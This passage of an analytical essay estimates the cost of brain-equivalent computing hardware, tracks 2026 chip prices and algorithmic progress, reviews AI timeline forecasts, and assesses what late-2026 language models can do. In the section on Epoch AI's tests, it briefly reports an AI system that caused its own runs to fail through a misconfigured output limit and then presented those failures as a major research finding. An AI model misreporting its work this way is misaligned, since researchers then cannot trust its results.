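AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* spreads the purchase price over five years and gives a similar range for arithmetic, from $2 an hour to $700 billion an hour. It also estimates the cost of communication, measured in links followed per second (TEPS). In 2015, a machine cost about 26 cents an hour, including energy, for every billion TEPS, so matching the brain's estimated 18 to 640 trillion TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The same machine provides both communication and arithmetic, so a buyer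 doesn't pay for them separately. But a project that needed the brain's communication speed would have paid at least 1,500 times the arithmetic cost based on Moravec's estimate.

### A formula for the date of parity

In 2017, AI Impacts combined prices, trends and brain estimates in one formula:

T = log_R(H ÷ C)

T is the number of years until human-level hardware arrives. H is the speed in FLOP/s that each dollar must buy, C is the speed a dollar buys now, and R is the factor by which C grows each year. For example, if C is an eighth of H and doubles every year, T is three years.

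To find H, AI Impacts again used a worker who costs $100 an hour. Three years is about 26,000 hours, so a machine that lasts three years can cost $2.6 million and match that rate. AI Impacts put the brain at 1 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s, derived from the TEPS range. Dividing this range by $2.6 million gives the first row of the table.

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H, FLOP/s needed per dollar | 0.4 × 10^10 | 13 × 10^10 |
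| C, FLOP/s per dollar in 2017 | 0.3 × 10^9 | 30 × 10^9 |
| R, yearly growth factor | 1.16 | 1.78 |

The earliest date combines the lowest H with the highest C, and the latest date does the opposite:

Earliest: log_1.16(0.4 × 10^10 ÷ 30 × 10^9) ≈ −14 years

Latest: log_1.16(13 × 10^10 ÷ 0.3 × 10^9) ≈ 41 years

Parity could therefore fall anywhere from 2003 to 2058. Both calculations use the slower growth rate because it moves both dates further from 2017. If a dollar already bought more than enough in 2017, slower growth means that it passed the required level longer ago. With the faster rate of 1.78, the range shrinks to between 3.5 years before 2017 and 10.5 years after it.

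AI Impacts then repeated the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. The result was −14 to 22 years for this range of brain estimates and −31 to 99 years for a much wider set. The chance that parity had already happened was roughly 20 to 40%. AI Impacts weighted the narrower set at 60% and the wider at 40%. If one set gave 20% and the other 40%, the weighted average would be 28% or 32%. It settled on a 30% chance that human-level hardware already existed, 45% that it would arrive by 2040 and 25% that it would come later, but said it was not confident in these numbers.

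Most of the uncertainty came from the estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s requires only 3.8 × 10^8 FLOP/s per dollar. With that estimate, the formula gives parity before the end of 2019, even with the lowest value of C and the slowest growth.

### Prices in 2026

Epoch AI divides the combined peak speed of all AI chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doubling a chip's speed by halving its precision does not raise the figure. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second, or about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s at 16 bits.

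Epoch AI still estimated in November 2026 that performance per dollar was growing by 49% a year, with a margin of error from 36 to 66%. The growth is uneven, but performance per dollar has followed a similar average over a longer period. It rose by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful, a 37-fold improvement in performance per dollar, which is also 49% a year.

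With these values of C and R, and AI Impacts' original H, the formula gives a parity date between 2018 and the end of 2026. This range is optimistic because Epoch AI counts only the price of the chip and assumes the chip always runs at peak speed. If the rest of the machine doubles the price and real programs reach 40% of peak speed, a dollar buys a fifth as much computing, and the range becomes 2022 to 2031.

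An H100 does about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying about $2.74 an hour for one in October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Buying an H100 for $26,000, the price Epoch AI gives for 2025, and using it continuously for five years costs 59 cents an hour. The rest of the rent covers the server, network, building, electricity, idle time and the owner's profit.

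The next table updates Grace's prices. The purchase prices assume the average AI chip sold in late 2025, a five-year lifetime and constant use at peak speed. The rental prices use the H100 at $2.74. All the 2026 figures assume 16-bit precision. Carlsmith published his estimate after 2015, so its 2015 price is calculated at Grace's rate.

| Brain estimate | 2015 | 2026, chips only | 2026, rented, at peak speed | 2026, rented, at 40% of peak |
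|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | $3 | $0.01 | $0.08 | $0.21 |
| Carlsmith | $100 | $0.26 | $2.74 | $6.85 |
| Kurzweil, 10^16 | $1,000 | $2.60 | $27 | $69 |
| Spiking network, 10^18 | $100,000 | $260 | $2,700 | $6,900 |
| Electrophysiology | $1 billion | $2.6 million | $27 million | $69 million |
| Metabolome | $1 trillion | $2.6 billion | $27 billion | $69 billion |

Hardware to match any estimate up to 10^16 FLOP/s now costs less per hour than a worker paid $100 an hour, even on the least favourable assumptions. The prices in the last two rows are notional. At 40% of peak performance, an electrophysiological simulation would need 25 million H100s, about half of all the AI chips that manufacturers will have sold by the end of 2026. It would probably also need at least 32-bit precision, at which an H100 is about 15 times slower.

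Precision also helps explain why AI Impacts found such different trends. In 2015, Grace put the price of hardware at $3 per 10^9 FLOP/s. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 260 times as much speed at 16 bits. That is a tenfold improvement every 4.4 years, close to the four years Grace estimated. At 32 bits, an H100 provides only about eight times as much speed per dollar as Grace's figure. That is a tenfold improvement every 12 years, within the slower range that AI Impacts gave in 2017. This second rate may understate progress, because the H100 is an expensive way to do 32-bit arithmetic. But much of the fall in the price of a brain's worth of arithmetic clearly depends on accepting less precise numbers.

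Rents don't follow chip prices closely. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the H100's rent falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then staying almost flat until March 2026. By February 2026 the chips were sold out for customers without a contract, and contract prices rose that spring. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median rent for the newest generation of chips rising from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, which may partly reflect changes in the mix of chips on offer.

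Moravec's reason for a low price limit still applies in a different form. Owners rent their chips to whoever pays most, so the hourly price depends on what else the chips could be used for. If brain-like programs could replace expensive workers, demand for chips would rise, and renting hardware equivalent to a brain might cost much more than making it.

### Paying for memory and communication

A buyer who needs more than arithmetic pays far more. Renting Nvidia's newer B200 cost $3.68 an hour in April 2026, according to SemiAnalysis. The table below applies that price to the earlier counts of B200s, which assume one byte per synapse and one spike per synapse each second.

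| What the chips must provide | B200s needed | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits | 0.22 | $0.82 |
| Bandwidth to read each synapse that receives a spike | 13 | $48 |
| Memory for every synapse | 560 | $2,060 |

Memory costs about 2,500 times as much as arithmetic. At 49% a year, chips would take almost 20 years to improve by that factor, so the dispute over how much a human-level AI must store affects its price more than a decade of progress in chips would. If Byrnes is right, one B200 is enough and costs at most $3.68 an hour.

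Slow storage is much cheaper. AI Impacts estimated that the brain stores 10 to 100 terabytes, which would have cost only $300 to $3,000 to hold on hard disks in 2015, or at most 7 cents an hour over five years. But disks find scattered data far too slowly for a program that must look up synapses whenever spikes arrive.

The cost of communication has fallen more slowly than the cost of arithmetic. The 8,192 H100s that set the Graph500 record of 410 trillion TEPS would rent for about $22,000 an hour at $2.74 each. At that rate, matching the central estimate for the brain, 73 trillion TEPS, would cost about $4,000 an hour, with a range of $1,000 to $35,000 across AI Impacts' estimates. The price per TEPS has therefore fallen about fivefold since 2015, or 22-fold if we count only the chips' purchase price, spread over five years. AI Impacts expected TEPS to become ten times cheaper every four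 years, which would have cut the price several hundredfold.

Memory also determines the cost of a detailed copy of a brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* starts from the more detailed of the two models that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed, which needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. An H100 does 67 × 10^12 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, so the arithmetic alone would take about 200,000 chips. Reading every synapse 10,000 times a second would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million. A program that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives could run 10 to 50 times faster, and 16-bit numbers could double the speed again.

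After those savings, the chips are more than fast enough, so the number needed depends on how much data they must hold. The essay estimates that an emulation would need 3 to 5 petabytes and 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, which would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour at $2 per chip per hour. This looks too low, because 3 to 5 petabytes would fill the memory of 37,500 to 62,500 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting that many chips at October 2026 prices would cost $100,000 to $170,000 an hour, unless programmers could compress the data.

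Even at the essay's lower central price of $40,000 an hour, an emulation running at one to five times human speed would cost 40 to 200 times as much as a worker paid $200 an hour for the same work. A leading language model can already write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, about a millionth of what it would cost to have an emulation write one.

### Which price forecasts came true?

Moravec's forecast of the 2020s was right for arithmetic. At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on average AI chips bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s at 16 bits, three times his brain estimate converted to FLOP/s. However, a buyer can't purchase a twenty-sixth of an H100, and a chip also needs a computer around it. In 2009 he allowed another 20 to 30 years because price cuts had slowed since 1990, but his original forecast was more accurate.

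He was badly wrong about memory. He observed that computers had always come with about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, and thought customers would keep it that way. His $1,000 machine would therefore have had 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of 10^14 synapses. A $1,000 share of an H100 has about 3 gigabytes, less than 1/30,000 of that. Ordinary computer memory is cheaper than the fast memory on an AI chip, but the difference is much too small to make up for this.

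Kurzweil's prediction that $1,000 would buy hardware equivalent to a human brain in 2023 did not come true. *The coming problem of our iPhones being more intelligent than us* (2015) reports that he had by then moved the date from 2023 to around 2020, because graphics chips suited brain-like software. In 2023, an H100 graphics chip cost $30,000, so $1,000 bought about 6.6 × 10^13 operations a second, even at 8 bits. That is about 1/300 of the 2 × 10^16 he had estimated for the brain in 1999. If the speed that $1,000 buys grows by 49% a year, it will reach his estimate in about 2037. He had expected that speed to cost one cent by then.

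Of Sandberg and Bostrom's two dates for a $1 million spiking network, one will probably be too early and the other too late. At the end of 2025, $1 million bought about 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s at 16 bits, a tenth of the figure they listed. If the trend holds, the price will fall to $1 million in about 2032, or 2036 if we include the cost of the rest of the machine and assume that programs reach 40% of peak speed.

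Grace expected hardware for Kurzweil's 10^16 FLOP/s to cost $100 an hour by 2019. The cost of renting enough H100s fell to that level by late 2023 if the chips ran at peak speed, and by early 2025 if they ran at 40% of peak. She expected hardware for the spiking network to reach the same price in 2027. The hourly cost of buying the chips alone should fall to $100 in about 2028, about a year after her estimate. The cost of renting them at 40% of peak would take until about 2037 to fall that far, and only if rents fall as fast as chips improve.

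### Power and electricity bills

LineShine's 42.2 megawatts are about two million times the brain's 20 watts, but the machine is also 2,200 times as fast as Carlsmith's central estimate. A fairer comparison, using figures from TOP500 (2026), is the power each machine needs for 10^15 FLOP/s:

| Machine | Total power (megawatts) | Kilowatts for 10^15 FLOP/s | Multiple of the brain's power |
|---|---|---|---|
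| LineShine | 42.2 | 19.2 | 960 |
| El Capitan | 29.7 | 16.4 | 820 |
| Frontier | 24.6 | 18.2 | 910 |
| Aurora | 38.7 | 38.2 | 1,900 |
| JUPITER Booster | 15.8 | 15.8 | 790 |

These figures use 64-bit HPL speeds. If El Capitan draws about the same power on the mixed-precision test, it needs only 1.8 kilowatts for 10^15 operations a second, about 90 times the power the brain uses.

The brain's advantage in energy efficiency depends on the estimate of its speed. LineShine performs 52 billion FLOPs per joule, according to TOP500. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^12 FLOP/s, as Freitas's estimate implies, it gets 50 billion FLOPs per joule and is no more efficient than LineShine. If it does the equivalent of 10^17 FLOP/s, it is almost 100,000 times as efficient.

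Electricity is cheap compared with wages, which is a common reply to some people's view that the brain's low power use shows computers are still far from competing with it. A machine that uses 10,000 times as much power as a brain draws 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A machine would have to use 50,000 times the brain's power for its electricity to cost as much as a $100-an-hour worker. At LineShine's efficiency, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s takes about $1.90 of electricity an hour.

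The brain's 20 watts also leave out the rest of the body, which uses about four times as much energy as the brain. Growing food is inefficient, because plants typically store only about 1% of the energy in sunlight, while good solar panels capture about 20%. An employer pays for all of this through wages. LineShine's 42.2 megawatts similarly leave out the energy used to make its chips.

The reply fails for brain simulations that need much more computing power. At LineShine's 64-bit efficiency, the 10^18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom list for a spiking network would take 19 megawatts, and the electricity would cost $1,900 an hour. At El Capitan's mixed-precision speed, it would cost about $180 an hour, still more than the worker's pay. An electrophysiological simulation at LineShine's efficiency would take 192 gigawatts, the output of nearly 200 large power stations, and the electricity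 alone would cost $19 million an hour.

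## How much of the comparison depends on software?

For about ten years, hardware fast enough for Carlsmith's central estimate has cost no more than a highly paid worker, so hardware can't have been the only obstacle to human-level AI. Developers also needed the right programs, which they now produce mainly by training. The best language models of late 2026 do much skilled work, probably using no more than about 10^15 FLOP/s per conversation, but they still fall short of a good employee on many ordinary tasks.

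### Does fast hardware bring the software with it?

Moravec gave hardware the most weight. Carlsmith quotes his reply to the economist Robin Hanson: "under current circumstances, I think computer power is the pacing factor for AI". Kurzweil agreed only in part. He spent a chapter of his 2005 book on how people would obtain the software, chiefly by studying the brain, and he expected human-level AI in 2029, six years after his date for brain-equivalent hardware at $1,000. Critics such as the computer scientists Jaron Lanier and Stuart Russell object that matching the brain's computing power means little by itself.

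AI Impacts treats hardware and software as partial substitutes. It calls software human-level if it uses hardware as efficiently as the brain does to produce any human behaviour. Worse software can then reach the same ability on better hardware. *On AI and Compute*, an online essay from March 2019, gives a simple equation for this:

capability = computing power × effectiveness of the algorithms

LineShine is 2,200 times as fast as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. If faster hardware can make up for less efficient software, LineShine could match a person with software that needs 2,200 times as much computation as the brain. Faster hardware can't always make up for what the software lacks, though, because a program with no way to learn won't start learning on a faster machine.

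People have also used the equation to draw opposite conclusions from the same fact. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computation used by the largest AI projects had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. The essay's author first took this as a sign that AI was more advanced than it looked. Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought it meant the algorithms were worse than people had assumed, because everyone could already see what the systems could do. The right conclusion depends on how accurately people can judge a system's capability from the outside.

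Grace's test was whether hardware would reach parity with the brain without much happening in AI. At her 2015 prices, 10^15 FLOP/s cost $100 an hour, and no human-level program appeared in the next few years. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is right, hardware alone was not decisive. If the brain's work takes 10^18 FLOP/s, the test can't be applied yet, because that much hardware still rents for thousands of dollars an hour. The years after 2015 were also eventful, because AI improved very quickly. Much of the improvement came from using more computation, which is what we would expect if hardware and software both matter.

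### Running a system and training it

Brain estimates like 10^15 FLOP/s describe the speed needed to run a finished system. A person also spends decades learning. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so at that speed a brain's lifetime of computation comes to:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

One H100 running at its 16-bit peak would take 30 years to do this much computation. A thousand of them at 40% of peak would take 29 days and cost about $1.9 million to rent at October 2026 prices.

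Developers can estimate a language model's training total from two published numbers. Each stored value takes about 2 FLOPs per token when the model runs and about 4 more when training adjusts it, so the total is roughly 6 × values used per token × tokens of training text. The table uses this rule for the last four models, and the figures for the first two come from *On AI and Compute* and from a comment discussed below.

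| System | Released | Training total (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (plays Go) | 2017 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM (Google) | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.0 |

The companies with the most capable models no longer publish these numbers, but their hardware gives some idea of the scale. A cluster of 100,000 H100s that trains for 100 days at 40% of its peak speed performs 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 350 lifetimes.

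The computation used to train AI systems matched that of a human brain over a lifetime around 2022, several years after developers could run a system at the brain's speed. Language models became widely useful around then too, but the match may be a coincidence, because it depends on Carlsmith's central figure. A commenter in the online discussion of *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a 2022 post by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, used 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain instead. At that rate, a lifetime takes only 10^23 FLOP, a third of what it took to train GPT-3. The commenter thought GPT-3 was equivalent to at most a tenth of a brain, and concluded that the brain gets at least ten times as much out of each operation.

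A machine may also need much more experience than a person. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. A commenter in *On AI and Compute* estimated that a person would need about 300 years to play as many games as it played before beating its predecessor. The same commenter estimated that people learn language from the equivalent of a few billion tokens. Kimi K2's training text contained 15.5 trillion tokens, several thousand times as many.

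Others in the discussion thought this comparison was unfair because a child also learns from its senses, which by the commenter's own figures supply about 10^15 bits in 30 years. Even at 20 bits per token, Kimi K2's training text contains a third of that. One reader argued that evolution had done much of the training before birth. The commenter replied that the genome is far too small to specify what the synapses store, so nearly all of that information must come from experience.

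If a brain-like system needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, its training would take 10^27 FLOP. The Colossus 2 site could do that in about 19 days at 40% of peak, if one developer could use every chip. Hardware for training at this scale is therefore now attainable, though a lack of suitable data might still be an obstacle.

### How fast do algorithms improve?

Better algorithms let developers get the same result with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, and usually measure it by how much the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls each year.

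Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes Cotra's summary of an early measurement of software progress in image classifiers. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, retrained six models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each was as accurate as AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation needed to reach that accuracy had halved about every 16 months.

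Recent estimates for language models are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into one capability score and relates that score to training computation:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here b is the quality of the algorithms, and k is how much the score rises for each unit increase in ln(training FLOP). The researchers estimated k at 0.168 and found that b rises by 0.297 a year. Capability therefore stays constant if ln(training FLOP) falls by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means the computation needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six. Much of the uncertainty comes from k, because a small change in it changes the result a lot.

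*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a more practical measure of ability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, rates each model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in hours of a human expert's time, that it completes about half the time. The paper estimates how much of the growth in time horizons came from extra training computation and attributes the rest to algorithms. It puts algorithmic improvement at 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 37.

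| Measurement | Yearly reduction in computation | Reduction over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 times | 13 times |
| Language models, by time horizon | 3.5 times | 530 times |
| The same, low end of the interval | 1.9 times | 25 times |
| Language models, by capability score | 6 times | 7,800 times |

These rates are fast relative to the range of estimates of the brain's computation. If software improves 3.5-fold a year, a requirement of 10^18 operations falls to 10^15 in about five and a half years. Chips, improving at 49% a year, would take 17 years to achieve the same reduction. The rates apply to training, however, and the computation needed to run a model may not fall as quickly.

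*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on whether researchers can separate software from hardware in this way. Some methods save a larger share of computation on larger models. Suppose a method halves the computation for a small model but cuts it by 90% for a very large one. A developer who adopts it and then builds bigger models each year will seem to make steady algorithmic progress without discovering anything new. The training computation of notable models has grown about fourfold a year, so much of the measured progress may result from that growth and might slow if developers stopped building larger machines. The measured rate also depends on which older algorithm researchers compare against, so progress can look unlimited or nonexistent.

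### Cotra's forecast from biological anchors

In 2020 Cotra used brain estimates to forecast when developers could train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy, her employer, had commissioned Carlsmith's investigation partly to supply this forecast. She called her starting points biological anchors. The main method had four steps:

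1. Choose the size of an artificial network from an estimate of the brain's computation.
2. Use measured trends to estimate how much data a network of that size needs, which gives a training total.
3. Project how much computation developers could afford each year, from trends in spending, hardware prices and algorithms.
4. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the training total.

The second step required guessing how long the network must work at a task before it gets feedback on how well it did. If feedback comes after an hour instead of a second, each lesson uses 3,600 times as much computation. Cotra tried lengths from seconds to years and also included other anchors. The most extreme was the total computation done by the brains of all animals throughout evolution, and she attributed nearly all of that computation to nematode worms. The weighted result put transformative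 AI in the early 2050s.

Cotra's main error turned out to be her estimate of algorithmic progress. The compute needed to train image classifiers to a fixed performance had been halving every 16 months, but she assumed a halving time of two and a half years, or an improvement of about 30% a year, because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a narrow test. She warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of her model. Astral Codex Ten reports that a later review by John Crox, using Epoch AI's data, found that training efficiency had tripled each year. The 16-month figure came from matching AlexNet, which was an easy task by then, and measured progress is much faster on hard tasks.

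Crox compared the growth in effective computation, the amount available multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Cotra's forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson had it growing 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Suppose AI had to cross twelve powers of ten, roughly the distance in Cotra's model:

At 3.6-fold a year: 12 ÷ log10(3.6) ≈ 22 years

At 10.7-fold a year: 12 ÷ log10(10.7) ≈ 12 years

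Davidson's own model, which also allowed for AI that helps with AI research, had given 2043. With the measured growth rates it gives 2030.

The brain estimate affects this kind of forecast less than one might expect. Research published in 2022 found that a network ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes about 100 times as much computation. At 10.7-fold growth a year, that delays the forecast date by only two years. The forecast also barely changes if it uses only the brain-based anchor with lessons lasting hours to days.

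Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole method because he distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. For example, nobody could have bought an aeroplane at any price in 1900, but by 1920 they could. He also argued that if current methods wouldn't pay off until the 2050s, people would probably find better ones first. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 review concludes that no such new approach has appeared, and that progress since 2020 has mostly followed measurable trends in computation. Yudkowsky was still right to expect AI before the 2050s, although it was the current methods that paid off early.

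In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the forecasting method but still found it useful for setting limits on the date. Even by that standard the model was too confident, since it gave a less than 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI testing group Apollo Research, attributed this overconfidence to the model's use of fixed values for uncertain rates, such as how fast algorithms improve.

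Cotra has since moved her own dates earlier several times. Cotra (2022) put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. One reason was that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to be transformative, and she thought it might need less training than AI able to do all science. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, she said she expected AI research to be automated in the early 2030s.

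Cotra's short-term forecasts have also been too cautious. In January 2026 she guessed that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported that a model released in February already scored about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. She raised her end-of-year guess to more than 100 hours.

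Forecasters now rely less on comparisons with the brain. The model that Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* still estimates how much effective computation an automated programmer needs, but from measurements of AI systems, such as their time horizons and how much they speed up programmers' work. This avoids the uncertainty about neurons and synapses, though nobody knows how long a time horizon an automated programmer would need.

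### What happens if the software comes late?

If hardware matches the brain long before the software is developed, developers will already own far more hardware than one human-level system needs. People call this surplus a hardware overhang. Once the software exists, the owners could immediately run many copies of the system, or run fewer copies that think faster than humans.

In 2015, when the price of 10^15 FLOP/s first fell to $100 an hour, all the world's computers could have run at most about 1.5 million programs that each needed that speed. The AI chips that manufacturers will have sold by the end of 2026 could do the 8-bit arithmetic for about 105 million. An eleven-year delay in the software would therefore have raised the possible number of copies at least 70-fold. If each copy needed its own value for every synapse, memory would limit the number to tens of thousands.

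Training creates an overhang of its own, even when the software isn't late. Suppose a developer trains a language model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) and then uses the same chips to run it. Training takes 6 FLOPs per value per token and running takes 2, so the size of the model cancels out:

(6 × 15 × 10^12) ÷ (8.64 × 10^6) ÷ (2 × 50) ≈ 100,000

The chips have enough arithmetic capacity to run about 100,000 conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. The number would be lower where memory bandwidth slows the chips, but the developer would still have enough hardware to run a very large AI workforce as soon as training ends.

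Running one copy of the program much faster is harder than running many copies, because its processors have to keep exchanging results. If each millisecond of brain time requires a two-microsecond exchange, the program can't run more than 500 times faster than a brain, however many processors it uses.

A large hardware overhang is most likely if one missing discovery separates fast hardware from human-level AI. Progress since 2020 has been more gradual. Developers have used new chips as soon as they could get them, because each generation of models was useful enough to pay for more. Few machines are idle for lack of the right program, although a breakthrough in efficiency would still let the machines in use do much more.

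Developers can also assign the copies to AI research, which could speed up algorithmic progress. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only one company. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect an AI system in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the best human researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, assuming that faster research keeps producing still faster research.

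### How much computation does a language model use?

Developers publish the sizes of their open-weight models, which anyone can download. The table assumes that each model generates 50 tokens a second and takes 2 FLOPs for every value it uses. It leaves out the extra computation for processing earlier text in a long conversation.

| Model | Stored values | Values used per token | FLOP/s at 50 tokens a second | How many times larger 10^15 is |
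|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 4.1 × 10^13 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.7 × 10^12 | 270 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2 × 10^12 | 310 |

DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 divide their stored values into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Kimi K2 uses about 3% of its values at a time, which resembles the sparse lookup that Cannell expected of an efficient brain-like network. All three models have far fewer stored values than the brain has synapses. Kimi K2 would need 100 times as many to match 10^14 synapses.

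Fifty tokens a second is about 15 times as fast as people talk. At the speed of speech, Kimi K2 needs only about 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s, a five-thousandth of Carlsmith's estimate. That figure understates the computation involved, because many current systems write long passages of reasoning before they answer, just as people think before they speak. The brain also controls a body and processes vision. If language and concepts take up a tenth of it, the fairer comparison is with 10^14 FLOP/s. That is 31 times what Kimi K2 uses at 50 tokens a second and 2.5 times what Llama uses at the same speed.

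These models are one to two years old, and better ones might use much more computation. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, but the model's price gives a rough upper limit on the computation it uses. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the price as $40 per million tokens of output, or $0.00004 per token. That would rent an H100 for about a twentieth of a second, and at 40% of peak the chip performs 2 × 10^13 FLOP in that time. If the price of output covers its cost, a conversation at 50 tokens a second uses at most about 10^15 FLOP/s, which is close to Carlsmith's figure. The true number is probably lower, since Anthropic has other costs and generating text usually leaves a chip's arithmetic units idle while data loads from memory.

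### What can the models of late 2026 do?

In some fields the best models already do work that few people could. According to Mowshowitz, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Cotra (2026) notes in *Hurtling through 2026* that AI had proved dozens of obscure theorems by August 2026. AI agents have also written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a processor), each of which would take a person weeks or months.

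The same systems do less well at ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a short output limit for the models it was testing that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. The systems did better on clearly defined work like coding, and Epoch AI had already handed one job over to them, making basic charts.

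In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 scored 82% on average and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

### Was 10^15 FLOP/s too generous?

These results may mean that Carlsmith's estimate was higher than necessary. Models that use between 10^12 and 10^15 FLOP/s write, program and prove theorems faster than people do, as Drexler's lower figures would suggest. This wouldn't contradict Carlsmith, who expected the minimum to be lower than his estimate.

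The other interpretation is that much of the brain's computation supports abilities that the models still lack. They learn little that lasts from the work they do, and they need far more examples than a person to acquire a skill. The commenter who compared GPT-3 with the brain thought that learning speed is most of what we mean by intelligence, and that a larger network learns more from the same experience. A reader of *On AI and Compute* made a similar point. By the essay's count of cortical neurons, AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, was about level with a blackbird. But a blackbird has to cope with the whole physical world, and it can't learn by repeating fatal mistakes thousands of times.

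The failures in Epoch AI's tests mostly involve judgement, and better training may fix them without more computation per token. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than Fable 5.1 had a few weeks earlier, and Anthropic sells it for less. If the lower price means the model takes no more computation to run, the improvement came from software. That supports the first interpretation for work done through text, although prices are only indirect evidence of computation.

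Adding the ability to keep learning could take more computation, but wouldn't necessarily bring the total up to Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. With today's methods, a model that learned from every token would use 6 FLOPs per active parameter instead of 2. At 50 tokens a second, Llama 3.1 would then need 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and Kimi K2 about 10^13. To reach Carlsmith's figure, Llama would have to go over each experience about eight times, and Kimi K2 about a hundred times. People seem to replay some of their experiences during sleep, but nobody knows how much replay a machine would need to learn as well as they do.
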